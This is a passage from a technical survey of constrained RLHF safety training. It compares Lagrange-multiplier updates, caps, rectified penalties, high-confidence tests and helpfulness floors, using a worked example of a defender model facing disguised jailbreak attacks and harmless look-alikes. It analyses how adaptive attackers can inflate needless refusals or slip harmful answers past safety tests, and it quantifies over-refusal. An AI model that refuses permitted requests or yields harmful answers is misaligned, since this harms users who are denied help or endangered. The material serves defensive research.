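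In the worked example, where λ rises from 1 to 3 during a 50-step attack, a cap of 2 stops the rise halfway. Recovery then takes 200 quiet steps instead of 400, and extra refusals of look-alikes fall from about 30 to about 8, roughly as good as PI control. This assumes the cap applies to the stored multiplier. If the code caps only the weight used in training and lets the underlying sum keep growing, recovery still takes 400 quiet steps, with the weight staying at 2 for the first 200, and extra refusals fall only to about 21.

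In this example, the cap does not reduce safety against the new attack, because that attack succeeds whatever the value of λ. The cap does reduce safety against attacks that the defender recognises, since the defender refuses 88% of them at λ = 2 and 98% at λ = 3.

When an attack pushes λ* above the cap, the multiplier stays at Λ and the limit remains broken. With a cap of 2, J was about 0.19 in the earlier case where attacks and look-alikes were inseparable and each made up 40% of prompts. If the two groups grow to 50% each, J rises to 0.24 but the multiplier stays at 2. The limit no longer affects training, and the defender trades reward for lower cost at a fixed rate, giving up two units of reward to avoid one unit of cost.

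A developer may want a cap because, without one, an attacker who keeps J above the limit for long enough can make the defender refuse almost any harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one. The cap bounds how much attacks can increase refusals of harmless requests. But the developer has to notice when the multiplier stays at the cap, because from then on only a change to the prompts, the cost model or the limit itself can bring J back within the limit.

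### Choosing a cap from refusal rates

The refusal formula turns a tolerable rate of over-refusal into a cap. If the developer wants the defender to refuse at most a share ρ of look-alikes, and the reference model has even odds of refusing, solving the formula for λ gives

Λ = [r + β·ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))] / c

For ρ = 50%, the logarithm is zero and the cap is r/c. With r = 1 and c = 0.2, any cap under 5 keeps the refusal rate on look-alikes below 50% for any β. The same threshold holds if training divides by 1 + λ, since the division doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. The table shows stricter targets.

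| Highest tolerable refusal rate on look-alikes | Cap at β = 0.5 | Refusals of recognised attacks at that cap | Cap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | over 99.9% | 5.00 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 92% | 4.45 |
| 20% | 1.53 | 74% | 4.31 |

At β = 0.5, no cap can bring the rate down to 10%, because the defender refuses 12% of look-alikes even at λ = 0. At β = 0.1, the defender still refuses nearly all recognised attacks under every cap in the last column. A weaker KL penalty therefore makes a cap much more useful, if the developer has measured r and c accurately. The margin for error is small because the refusal rate climbs steeply just above the cap.

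Look-alikes also vary in cost, so a cap based on the average one will be too high for some. For example, a look-alike whose answer has a cost of 0.5 reaches even odds at λ = 2. It would be safer to score a set of benign look-alikes, subtract the cost of a refusal, and base the cap on a value near the top of the range. The calculation has to be repeated whenever the reward or cost model is retrained. The cap of 5.0 in PKU-Alignment's script matches the number above only by coincidence, since its scorers have different scales.

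None of these caps holds if the defender can't tell attacks from look-alikes. With equal numbers of each, answering has an average cost of 0.6, and the defender refuses more than half of the look-alikes once λ exceeds 1.67.

### A penalty that switches on at the limit

Pandit and colleagues removed the dual update. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, uses a rectified penalty, which is zero while the limit is met. Training maximises mean reward minus λ·max(0, J − d), with a fixed λ and the usual KL penalty. This is the expression for a capped multiplier with λ in place of Λ, so the two methods have the same best policy.

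Their theorem says that the best policy under the penalty earns at least as much reward as the constrained solution and breaks the limit by at most ε, provided that λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. The reasoning is short. The penalised policy must score at least as well as the constrained solution, which pays no penalty, so its penalty can't exceed the reward it gains by breaking the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, that gain is at most R_max. (If rewards can be as low as −R_max, this argument needs a λ twice as large.)

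The bound is very cautious. In the worked example, a tolerance of 0.01 would require λ = 100, whereas any λ above 2.78 removes the violation in all four cases in the earlier table. Pandit and colleagues use what they call a fixed moderate λ and report, after testing several values, that a reasonable one keeps safety high. They also say that Lagrangian methods can't offer such a guarantee. This is true of the final model produced by plain dual updates, but a capped multiplier has the same optimum. Their theorem applies to an exactly optimal policy, which neither method is sure to find, and it limits only the average harm, not the harm of each answer.

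The two methods behave differently during training. A rectified penalty has no memory, so it can't wind up. The pressure to refuse disappears at the next step when the mean cost falls below the limit, and returns at full strength when the cost rises above it. If λ is 10 and the solution needs an average weight of 2, the penalty will be on for about a fifth of the steps once training has settled, and which steps those are will depend largely on sampling error. A long attack is more dangerous because, while the limit stays broken, training moves towards the best policy for λ = 10, which refuses 88% of look-alikes in the worked example.

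If attackers change their prompts after the developer has chosen λ, the penalty can still be active more often in response. A fixed multiplier fails in the same way as a capped one, when the new mix of prompts requires a weight larger than λ.

Pandit and colleagues report that human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, on ordinary and jailbreak prompts. They also report large improvements over existing methods on jailbreaks. But they replaced the cost model at the same time, and the gains could come mostly from the new one, a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels. It agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. The jailbreaks came from a prepared dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how well the penalty would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Their labelling rule may also encourage over-refusal,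 because it counts any information that could help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intent.

### Solving for the multiplier before training

For a known set of prompts, a developer can calculate λ* without training the defender at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, used the closed-form policy to write the best achievable value of the Lagrangian as a function of λ alone. In the notation used here, it is

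D(λ) = β·E_x[ ln E_y exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) ] + λd

where E_x averages over prompts and E_y over the reference model's answers. This function is convex, and its slope at λ is d minus the mean cost of the best policy for that λ, so its lowest point is at λ*. Finding it takes only a stored set of answers with their reward and cost scores. In one illustration, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each, and simple gradient descent converged quickly. The developer then trains the language model once, with λ fixed at λ*.

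Moskovitz and colleagues warn that fixing the multiplier at its optimal value doesn't guarantee the constrained solution. Without a KL penalty, several policies can be equally good at λ*, and some of them break the limit. A KL penalty leaves exactly one best policy for each λ, though a real network may not reach it. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one-shot training with seven safety targets. The models fell short of the lower targets and overshot the higher ones, which made them less helpful.

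Zhang and colleagues instead re-estimated the multiplier after each pass through the training data, using 600 prompts and 64 fresh answers to each from the current model. This method, which started from the one-shot value of λ, came closer to every target and gave more helpful models at the same level of safety. Each estimate could in principle include the newest attacks, but Zhang and colleagues took their prompts from a fixed dataset.

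A multiplier calculated in advance doesn't change when a new attack arrives later. Suppose attacks and look-alikes each make up 20% of prompts and the defender can tell them apart, so λ* is 1.34. If both shares double and the developer retrains with the old multiplier, J doubles to 0.2. If the shares stay the same but attackers learn to imitate look-alikes perfectly, J rises to 0.14 and the defender refuses 40% of look-alikes instead of 19%. So fixing λ prevents windup but not over-refusal, because the defender must still treat prompts alike when it can't distinguish them.

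The developer could recalculate λ with little compute and retrain, but new attacks also make the calculation less reliable. If the reference model refuses a disguised attack 0.1% of the time, only one prompt in eight will have a refusal among 128 sampled answers. For the other prompts, the estimate includes no evidence that refusing would lower the cost.

Huang and colleagues also define the limit differently, as a required improvement over the reference model on the same prompts. If an unpleasant prompt raises the cost score of every possible answer equally, the increase cancels out and doesn't raise the multiplier. That removes one source of needless refusals. But the effect of an attack that works equally well on the reference model and the defender also cancels out, so the violation stays the same while actual harm rises. A developer using such a limit would need to track absolute harm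 separately.

### Setting the trade-off at inference

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), by Chittepu and colleagues, applies the multiplier at inference time and keeps the language model frozen. A binary search finds λ on a small set of calibration prompts, using the same convex function, and the system then scores possible answers by r − λc. In the simplest version, best-of-N, the model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. This version gave the best results among the inference-time methods they tested and came close to methods that fine-tune the model. LARA can also guide the choice of each token, but then λ is only approximately linked to the cost limit.

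LARA also caps λ. It searches between 0 and an upper bound, partly because the best value might otherwise be infinite. If the search stops at the upper bound and the mean cost on the calibration prompts is still above the limit, even the largest permitted weight was not enough.

Chittepu and colleagues warn that the calibration may be wrong if real users send different prompts. But after a new attack, a developer can recalibrate without retraining, then undo the change just as quickly when the attack ends, without leaving a tendency to refuse in the model's weights.

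LARA can't add answers that the model rarely writes. If the frozen model refuses a disguised attack 0.1% of the time, 16 samples will include a refusal in fewer than 2% of cases, and no value of λ can select a refusal that wasn't sampled. Look-alikes have the opposite problem. If the model is equally likely to answer or refuse, 16 samples almost always include both. With the worked example's numbers, best-of-N would then answer nearly every look-alike when λ is below 5 and refuse nearly every one when λ is above 5. A small recalibration of λ near 5 could change the response to a whole class of harmless requests.

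### When normalisation changes the multiplier's weight

Even a well-chosen multiplier may not have its nominal weight in the update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several answers to each prompt and standardises their scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each answer. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the order of operations matters when a multiplier is involved.

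Girgis and colleagues standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them, so that each standardised part has exactly the weight its multiplier specifies. The more obvious approach is to combine reward and cost into one score S and then standardise that. The weight on the standardised cost is then λ·σ_C/σ_S, where σ_C and σ_S are the standard deviations of the cost and of the combined score within the group. Because σ_S depends on λ, raising the multiplier for one constraint also changes the weight on the reward and on every other constraint. Girgis and colleagues also make the weights sum to one, which bounds them much as Safe RLHF's division does.

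In a simple grid world, an agent had to reach a goal, and could step on lava or let its battery run low at most 1% of the time. When training combined the scores before standardising them, violations fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. The agent was far more cautious than the limit required, much like a defender that refuses too often. When training standardised the scores separately, violations rose towards the permitted 1%.

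On a driving benchmark, combining first caused the opposite problem. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area was near its maximum, but compliance on real scenes was only 88.7%, compared with 92.8% for separate standardisation and a target of 99%. On grade-school maths problems, where the objective was short answers and correctness was one of the constraints, a 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% right with separate standardisation and 73.1% without it. PPO with a multiplier got 89.1% right, so separate standardisation mostly recovered what GRPO's normalisation had lost. All three tests used a fixed distribution of tasks and had no attacker.

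Standardising reward and cost separately could make over-refusal worse if a developer used a graded cost model. Suppose that, in a group of responses to a benign look-alike, answers get reward 1 and cost 0.2, and refusals get 0 for both. When training combines the scores first, standardising keeps only the sign of the difference between answering and refusing. The push towards answering is therefore as strong at λ = 4.9 as at λ = 1, and it reverses once λ exceeds 5. When training standardises each score separately, a cost of 0.2 counts as much as a cost of 1, and the push towards refusal begins once λ exceeds 1.

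Girgis and colleagues avoid this by using costs that are either 0 or 1. If all the answers in a group are harmless and the cost model correctly gives each one a 0, the costs don't vary and put no pressure on the defender to refuse. With graded scores, a developer could divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, which would keep a cost of 0.2 smaller than a cost of 1.

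## High-confidence safety constraints: what a cost limit guarantees when prompts change

Whichever update controls the multiplier, training only estimates mean cost from a sample of answers, so a model can appear to meet the limit d when it doesn't. An earlier method that shares some authors with LARA, high-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), addresses this problem. As described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), it trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic limit and returns the model only if it passes a statistical test on separate prompts. The test guards against unlucky sampling, but not against an attacker who changes the prompts after the model has passed.

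### A limit with a stated chance of failure

Safe RLHF requires J ≤ d. HC-RLHF requires

Pr(J ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

where J is the mean cost of the model that the procedure returns, and δ is the chance of failure that the developer accepts.

The developer sets aside some of the prompts as a safety set and trains a candidate model on the rest. The finished candidate answers the m prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores its answers. If the scores have mean C̄ and standard deviation s, the upper bound on mean cost is

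U = C̄ + t·s/√m

where t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ. The procedure returns the candidate if U ≤ d, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. (The published pseudocode compares the bound on raw costs with zero, which is right only when d = 0.)

The experiments used 4,000 safety prompts and δ = 0.1, which makes t about 1.28 and puts the bound only 2% of a standard deviation above the measured mean. In the worked example, where d = 0.1, a model whose answers each have a cost of 0 or 1 would pass with a measured mean of up to 0.094.

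Training uses a much larger margin than the final test. The multiplier enforces C̄ + K·s ≤ d, where K is four times the t/√n margin for one training batch plus twice the margin for the safety set. The margin is inflated because training evaluates models on the same prompts many times, which makes a candidate look more likely to pass than it is. With the published batch of 32 answers on each of four processors, K is about 0.5 if n is the whole batch and about 1 if n is one processor's share. The training margin is therefore 25 to 50 times the test margin. At K = 0.5, the worked example's limit of 0.1 becomes an effective limit of 0.024. HC-RLHF is therefore largely Safe RLHF with a tighter limit and a check at the end.

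The standard deviation term also changes which answers training discourages most. The penalty for one more point of cost becomes λ(1 + K(c − C̄)/s). At K = 0.5, this penalty is 2λ for an answer two standard deviations above the mean cost, but only λ for a benign look-alike of average cost. This might prevent some refusals of harmless requests, but the tighter limit also raises λ, which has the opposite effect.

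### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem is that HC-RLHF meets the probabilistic constraint. This holds because the procedure fails only if it returns a model whose true mean cost J exceeds the limit d. Any model it returns has passed the test, so its upper bound U is at most d. Failure therefore requires U < J, which happens with probability at most δ.

The t distribution is exact only if the average score is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation with thousands of prompts. If costs have known bounds, Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption but gives a wider margin. For costs between 0 and 1, the margin would be 0.017 instead of about 0.006. Under the theorem, "no solution found" also counts as safe. A developer who gets that result may go back to the base model, which hasn't passed any test.

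The cost scale is a more serious weakness. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. In Dai and colleagues' tests, a cost model trained that way was little better than chance at separating safe answers from unsafe ones. High confidence that mean cost is below zero is therefore weak evidence of how many answers a person would call safe.

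### What the experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, d = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But the test never rejected a candidate, so the candidates probably stayed within the limit because of the large training margin.

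Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF were also each used to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once at each of five cost limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. On 100 other prompts, a GPT judge rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated them less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, but this difference in harmfulness could just about be due to chance.

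The gain in helpfulness is puzzling because any policy that meets HC-RLHF's pessimistic limit also meets the ordinary one, so the tighter limit can't raise the best achievable reward. The gain must have another cause, such as a Safe RLHF run that ended far from its optimum. The experiments also didn't measure refusals of harmless prompts, which a limit this much tighter would probably increase.

### An attacker who moves after the test

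The proof requires each safety score to be an unbiased estimate of J, which holds only if the safety prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts that J averages over. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this and name adversarial adaptation as one way the guarantee can weaken.

Suppose a model has a measured mean cost of 0.05 on 4,000 prompts, where each cost is 0 or 1. The upper confidence bound on its mean cost is about 0.054, so it passes a limit of 0.1. An attacker then finds a way to disguise harmful requests that succeeds 95% of the time. Once these attacks make up more than 5.6% of prompts, the mean cost exceeds 0.1, even though the model and its test result haven't changed.

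A margin gives some protection. If costs span a range of width w, replacing a share v of the prompts can raise mean cost by at most w·v, so the limit still holds with the same confidence as long as v ≤ (d − U)/w. In the example, this allows the attacker to replace up to 4.6% of the prompts with any others. A larger safety set barely changes that figure, because it reduces only the sampling error.

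The developer could instead build the safety set by attacking the finished candidate. The prompts would then target the model being tested, but they wouldn't be independent if the attacker learns from each attempt, and the t-test assumes independence. The result would also apply only to that attacker at that time. Repeating the test each round gives unsafe models more chances to pass. With three rounds at δ = 0.1, the chance that at least one unsafe model passes could be as high as 30%, so the developer would need a δ of about 0.033 per round to keep the total at or below 10%.

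### Constraining the whole cost distribution

HC-RLHF, like Safe RLHF, limits only the mean. In a method called RAD, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the defender's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Let Q(p) be the cost that a share p of answers stay at or below. The constraint is

∫ w(p)·max(0, Q_ref(p) − Q_π(p)) dp ≥ m

where m is the required improvement and w sets how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights count every part alike. Putting all the weight on the top tenth limits the average cost of the worst 10% of answers, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). A multiplier enforces the constraint, as in Safe RLHF. Because RAD compares two distributions on the same scale, adding a constant to every cost makes no difference, which removes the problem with the zero point.

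The constraint is weaker than it looks because it adds up improvements and ignores deteriorations. With equal weights and m = 10, a defender that lowered the cost of 90% of answers by 12 points would score 10.8 and pass, however much worse the other 10% became. The paper's guarantee of lower risk therefore holds only if such deteriorations vanish, which, according to the paper, typically happens near the end of training. Giving the worst costs more weight removes most of this weakness.

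The results favour weighting the tail. The cost model rated 97% of the CVaR version's answers safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, 92% for equal weights and 88% for a version that targeted a single quantile. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, a GPT judge preferred the CVaR version in 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and preferred Safe RLHF in 25%. A version with exponentially rising weights was preferred to Safe RLHF by 28% to 20%, while Safe RLHF was slightly ahead of the version with equal weights. The gains are modest, with only three runs per version, and the CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF.

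Tail weighting could also reduce over-refusal. If successful attacks already fill the worst tenth of answers, an answer with a cost of 0.2 to a harmless prompt that resembles an attack falls outside that tenth, and refusing the prompt doesn't help meet the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues did not test this. HarmBench is a fixed set of prompts, so the results don't show how well RAD would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

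### The limit against an arbitrary opponent

*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proved the impossibility result that Stradi and colleagues restate. In its repeated game, a player and an opponent choose actions simultaneously at every step. The player wants a high average reward while keeping average cost under a limit. The benchmark is the reward of the best fixed mix of actions, chosen in hindsight, that would have met the limit. In some games, whatever algorithm the player uses, the opponent can stop it from both matching that benchmark and meeting the limit in the long run.

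The counterexample gives each side two actions and is easy to read as a defender facing disguised attacks. Each entry lists the reward, then the cost, and the limit on average cost is 0.

| | Harmless request | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Refuse | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

The defender must choose before it knows whether the prompt is an attack. If at most half the prompts are attacks, always answering meets the limit and earns 1 per step.

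The attacker sends only attacks until the defender's overall share of answers falls to three quarters. It then sends harmless requests for the same number of steps, and starts again. If the share never falls that far, the attacks never stop and average cost stays above the limit of 0.5. If it does, exactly half of all prompts have been attacks by the end of the cycle. Always answering would then have met the limit with a reward of 1, but the defender has answered at most 7/8 of the prompts, so its reward is at most 7/8. It had to answer less often during the attacks because it couldn't know that harmless requests would follow.

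Mannor and colleagues also show that the defender in this game can guarantee an average reward of 1 − q, where q is the share of attacks. At q = 0.5, that is half of what the best fixed policy would have earned. With a single constraint, no algorithm can guarantee more. A real defender sees each prompt before answering, so the result applies most directly to attacks the defender can't tell from harmless requests.

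If the opponent can't affect the constrained quantity, the impossibility disappears and the player can match the benchmark. A limit on harm doesn't meet this condition, since the attacker's prompts help determine the cost. A constraint measured on a fixed set of harmless requests could meet it.

### What bounded change makes possible

Later work recovers better guarantees by limiting how much the environment can change. It measures regret, the total reward lost relative to a benchmark, and total constraint violation. If both grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, their averages per round shrink to zero.

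Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, restart their estimates periodically to keep outdated data from biasing them. They compare their algorithm with the best policy for each round, a demanding benchmark, but assume that the developer knows in advance how much the environment will change in total. They also assume either that the developer knows how much the constraints will change between restarts, or that in every round some policy satisfies the limit by at least a known margin γ. Stradi and colleagues compare their algorithm with a single fixed policy and don't let safe rounds offset unsafe ones. In the table, which omits constants and logarithms, B is the total change from round to round, including changes in the best policy, and C is the total distance from one fixed environment.

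| Method | Main condition | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei | Known safe margin γ | T^(2/3)·B^(1/3)/γ | T^(2/3)·B^(1/3)/γ |
| Ding and Lavaei | Known change in constraints between restarts | from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4), times B^(1/3) | from T^(5/6) to T^(3/4), times B^(1/3) |
| Stradi and colleagues | C grows more slowly than T | √T + C | √T + C |

The second row has lower regret but higher violation. Both of Ding and Lavaei's rows are for small systems with finitely many states. With a simple form of function approximation, their rates worsen to T^(3/4).

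Refusing every prompt can usually provide the safe margin γ, and this margin also sets an upper bound on λ*. In the worked example, ignoring the KL penalty, the bound is 1/0.1 = 10 whatever the attacker does. Capping λ at 10 would therefore never prevent the defender from meeting the cost limit, but at λ = 10 the defender refuses 88% of look-alikes.

If attacks arrive in S abrupt waves, B grows in proportion to S, and the average violation in the first row scales as (S/T)^(1/3). To halve it, the time between waves must be eight times as long. C depends instead on how long a change lasts. In a run of 10,000 steps, a 50-step wave adds at most 50 times its size to C, but a new attack that starts halfway through and continues to the end adds up to 5,000 times its size, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

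Other methods accept a weaker benchmark. Stradi and colleagues cite an algorithm that handles fully adversarial constraints but guarantees only a fraction of the best reward. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) avoids the impossibility result by using a weaker comparison policy. All these guarantees, like the impossibility result, apply to systems much simpler than language models.

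### Limits that yield at a price

The developer can also let the limit itself move. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, relax a constraint by an amount u ≥ 0 and charge a price h(u) for doing so. Applied to the defender, the problem becomes

maximise R(π) − h(u) subject to J(π) ≤ d + u

λ* is the helpfulness gained per unit of extra slack, so relaxing the limit is worthwhile until λ* equals the marginal penalty h′(u). The limit therefore moves little unless meeting it greatly reduces helpfulness. If even blanket refusal breaks the original limit, the relaxed problem still has a solution, so λ no longer rises without bound.

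Take a quadratic price, h(u) = κu²/2. The terms of the Lagrangian that contain u are λu − κu²/2, which are largest at u = λ/κ. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses the same solution for a different learning problem. Replacing d with d + λ/κ in the plain dual update gives

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d − λ/κ))

The last term is a leak that removes a fraction α/κ of λ at every step, so old violations gradually stop counting. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* describes the general effect as regularising the dual function, which makes the problem easier to solve. Under a steady violation, λ settles at κ(J − d) and stays there however long the violation lasts. With κ = 5 and a violation of 0.4, it settles at 2.0.

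With α = 0.1, λ rises from 1 to only 1.64 during the worked example's 50-step wave, compared with 3 under the plain update. It then returns to 1 after about 20 quiet steps instead of 400, and extra refusals of look-alikes fall from about 30 to fewer than 2.

The leak also operates when there is no wave. λ can stay positive only if J stays above d by λ/κ, so with κ = 5, λ can't stay at 1 unless J is 0.3, three times the limit. Raising κ to 50 would reduce the excess from 0.2 to 0.02, but λ would then settle at 20 under a violation of 0.4, and a 50-step wave would produce almost as much windup as before.

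The penalty for relaxing the limit works better with a linear term. With h(u) = λ₀u + κu²/2, the best relaxation is zero until λ exceeds λ₀ and (λ − λ₀)/κ beyond that. The developer can set λ₀ near the multiplier's normal value, so that the limit stays in place in ordinary conditions and loosens only when λ rises above that value. With λ₀ = 1 and κ = 5, λ peaks at 2.27 in the short wave, returns to 1 after about 90 quiet steps and causes about 5 extra refusals. If the penalty has only the linear term, the limit can be relaxed without restriction once λ reaches λ₀, which is the same as capping the multiplier at λ₀.

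Hounie and colleagues tested quadratic penalties for loosening constraints on image classification. In one experiment, many devices trained a shared model, and the constraint required each device's error to stay close to the average. With devices ranked by accuracy, the resilient method was more accurate than an earlier method with fixed limits at 77% to 94% of ranks. The largest gain was 4.8 percentage points and the largest loss was 23.3. A similar pattern in safety training would concentrate the extra harm in the attacks that are hardest to stop. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, but neither paper involves an attacker who could deliberately make a constraint hard to meet.

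### Tight, reset and yielding limits in an attack wave

A developer who expects attacks to change can set a tight limit with a margin, reset the limit between rounds, or allow violations at a stated penalty. The table compares these choices using the worked example's formulas. In quiet conditions, attacks and look-alikes each make up 20% of prompts, and the defender can tell them apart. In the wave, each makes up 40%, the defender can't tell them apart, and the wave lasts long enough for λ to settle.

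| Limit | Quiet: attacks refused | Quiet: look-alikes refused | Quiet: J | Wave: both refused | Wave: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight, d = 0.05 | 90% | 24% | 0.05 | 90% | 0.05 |
| Fixed, d = 0.1 | 66% | 19% | 0.10 | 79% | 0.10 |
| Reset from 0.1 to 0.2 for the wave | 66% | 19% | 0.10 | 58% | 0.20 |
| Yielding, κ = 5 | 24% | 14% | 0.19 | 34% | 0.32 |
| Yielding above λ₀ = 1, κ = 5 | 55% | 17% | 0.12 | 51% | 0.24 |

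The tight limit protects a model most after training ends. If attacks and look-alikes both doubled after release and remained distinguishable, J would rise from 0.05 to 0.1, still within the developer's tolerance. However, the tight limit makes the model refuse more harmless requests all the time, and many more during a disguised attack. It also slows recovery from short waves. In the 50-step wave, lowering d from 0.1 to 0.075 extends the recovery from 400 to 850 quiet steps and raises extra refusals from about 30 to about 64. At d = 0.05, λ would not fall at all, because J settles at exactly that level after the wave.

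Resetting the limit does nothing within a round, so a short wave of attacks causes the same windup in λ as under a fixed limit. Restarting λ at the next round, as Dai and colleagues did, stops the windup from carrying over. A reset does let someone look at the attacks before deciding whether to loosen the limit, or to tighten it as Safe RLHF did when it moved the limit from 0 to −3. But a round of Safe RLHF took weeks, and an automated attacker can change its prompts much faster.

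A yielding limit reacts within the run and is the only one of the three that automatically lowers the refusal floor, which becomes 1 − (d + u)/q. However, an attacker who keeps attacking can also use it to get more harmful answers. In the wave, the version that yields above λ₀ = 1 cuts refusals of look-alikes from 79% to 51% but raises J from 0.10 to 0.24. That increase is easier to accept during training than in a released model, so a developer could let the limit yield during training and still require the final model to pass a test like HC-RLHF's, at the original limit and on the newest attacks.

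## Making helpfulness the constraint

The methods so far maximize helpfulness within a limit on harm. A developer can instead require a minimum level of helpfulness and train the defender to minimize harm while meeting it. If the prompts stay fixed, both approaches can lead to the same defender. If an attacker changes the prompts, the defender refuses more often under a harm limit and causes more harm under a helpfulness minimum.

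### The same trade-offs on fixed prompts

With F as the floor, the reversed problem is

minimise J(π) subject to R(π) ≥ F

With helpfulness as the constraint, the Lagrangian is J(π) + μ(F − R(π)), where μ ≥ 0 is the multiplier on helpfulness. The dual update raises μ while helpfulness is below the floor F and lowers it while helpfulness is above F. For any fixed μ > 0, the defender maximises R(π) − J(π)/μ, which is the objective of harm-limited training with λ = 1/μ.

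The solutions match as well. Let π* be the best policy under a harm limit d, with a multiplier λ* above zero, and set the floor at F = R(π*). Because π* maximises R − λ*J, every other policy π satisfies

λ*(J(π) − J(π*)) ≥ R(π) − R(π*)

If π meets the floor, the right-hand side is at least zero, so π is at least as harmful as π*. Varying d or F therefore traces the same trade-off curve.

The argument assumes that the prompts don't change, that the harm limit binds, that a finite λ* exists and that training finds the exact optimum. The last assumption often fails for neural networks. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) points out that a trained model may break the constraint even at the optimal multiplier. The two approaches may then produce different models even on identical prompts.

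The KL penalty also has to stay with the reward. If the developer attaches it to harm instead, with strength η, the best policy is

π_μ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((μr(x, y) − c(x, y)) / η)

This is the harm-limited policy with λ = 1/μ and β = η/μ. Raising μ now also weakens the pull towards the reference model relative to the reward, so if μ overshoots, the defender could become too compliant and more likely to exploit errors in the reward model.

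Windup can still happen, but in the opposite direction. If the defender falls 0.4 short of the floor for 50 steps and then exceeds it by 0.05, μ takes 400 steps to return to its starting value, just as λ did in the worked example. During that time, the defender answers too readily.

### When the attacker moves

The developer can measure helpfulness on a fixed set of harmless requests that the attacker doesn't write. Unlike mean cost, helpfulness on this set can change only if the defender changes. A burst of attacks therefore can't affect μ until training has changed how the defender treats harmless requests.

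In the worked example, the defender can't tell disguised attacks from their look-alikes. When the attacks' share of prompts doubles from 20% to 40%, the refusal rate needed to meet a harm limit of 0.1 rises from 50% to 75%. If the defender must instead answer at least 90% of prompts, the refusal rate stays at 10%, and the mean harm per prompt from attacks rises from 0.18 to 0.36.

The table shows what happens to μ when η = 0.5, the starting odds are even, there are equal numbers of attacks and look-alikes, and the model is rewarded only for answering harmless requests. Mean cost here includes the 0.2 for each answered look-alike.

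| Share of prompts in each group | Can the defender tell them apart? | Resting μ | Refusal rate on attacks | Refusal rate on look-alikes | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 1.30 | 88% | 10% | 0.06 |
| 20% | No | 3.40 | 10% | 10% | 0.22 |
| 40% | Yes | 1.30 | 88% | 10% | 0.12 |
| 40% | No | 3.40 | 10% | 10% | 0.43 |

Doubling both groups leaves μ unchanged, whereas under the harm limit it raised λ from 1.34 to 2.11 in the separable case. A better disguise raises μ, because the pressure to refuse attacks then also applies to look-alikes, and the floor has to counteract it. If only the disguised attacks doubled, to 40% of prompts with look-alikes at 20%, μ would have to reach about 5.5. μ is therefore steadier than λ under a harm limit, but the attacker can still influence it through the defender.

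In the first row, the defender refuses more attacks and fewer look-alikes than it did under the harm limit, where it refused 66% of attacks and 19% of look-alikes. Most of that improvement comes from removing the reward of 1 that the earlier example gave the defender for answering attacks, not from changing the constraint. A developer who keeps the harm limit could also remove that reward.

Which outcome is better depends on how bad the harm is. If 40 of every 100 prompts in the simple disguised case are attacks and 40 are look-alikes, the defender answers 36 attacks and refuses 4 look-alikes under the floor. Under the limit, it answers 10 attacks and refuses 30 look-alikes. The limit therefore prevents 26 harmful answers but causes 26 more needless refusals, which is better if a harmful answer is worse than a needless refusal.

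But real traffic may contain far fewer attacks than the training mix. If a released model keeps these refusal rates and receives one disguised attack for every 1,000 look-alikes, it will needlessly refuse 1,000 requests for each harmful answer it prevents. The company behind a general assistant would be unlikely to accept that many refusals to prevent insults or crude jokes, and would prefer a floor on helpfulness, but it should accept them if the harmful answer could help someone build a biological weapon. A floor on helpfulness puts no upper bound on harm, so a limit on harm is safer when the harms are severe, even though it lets an attacker make the defender less useful.

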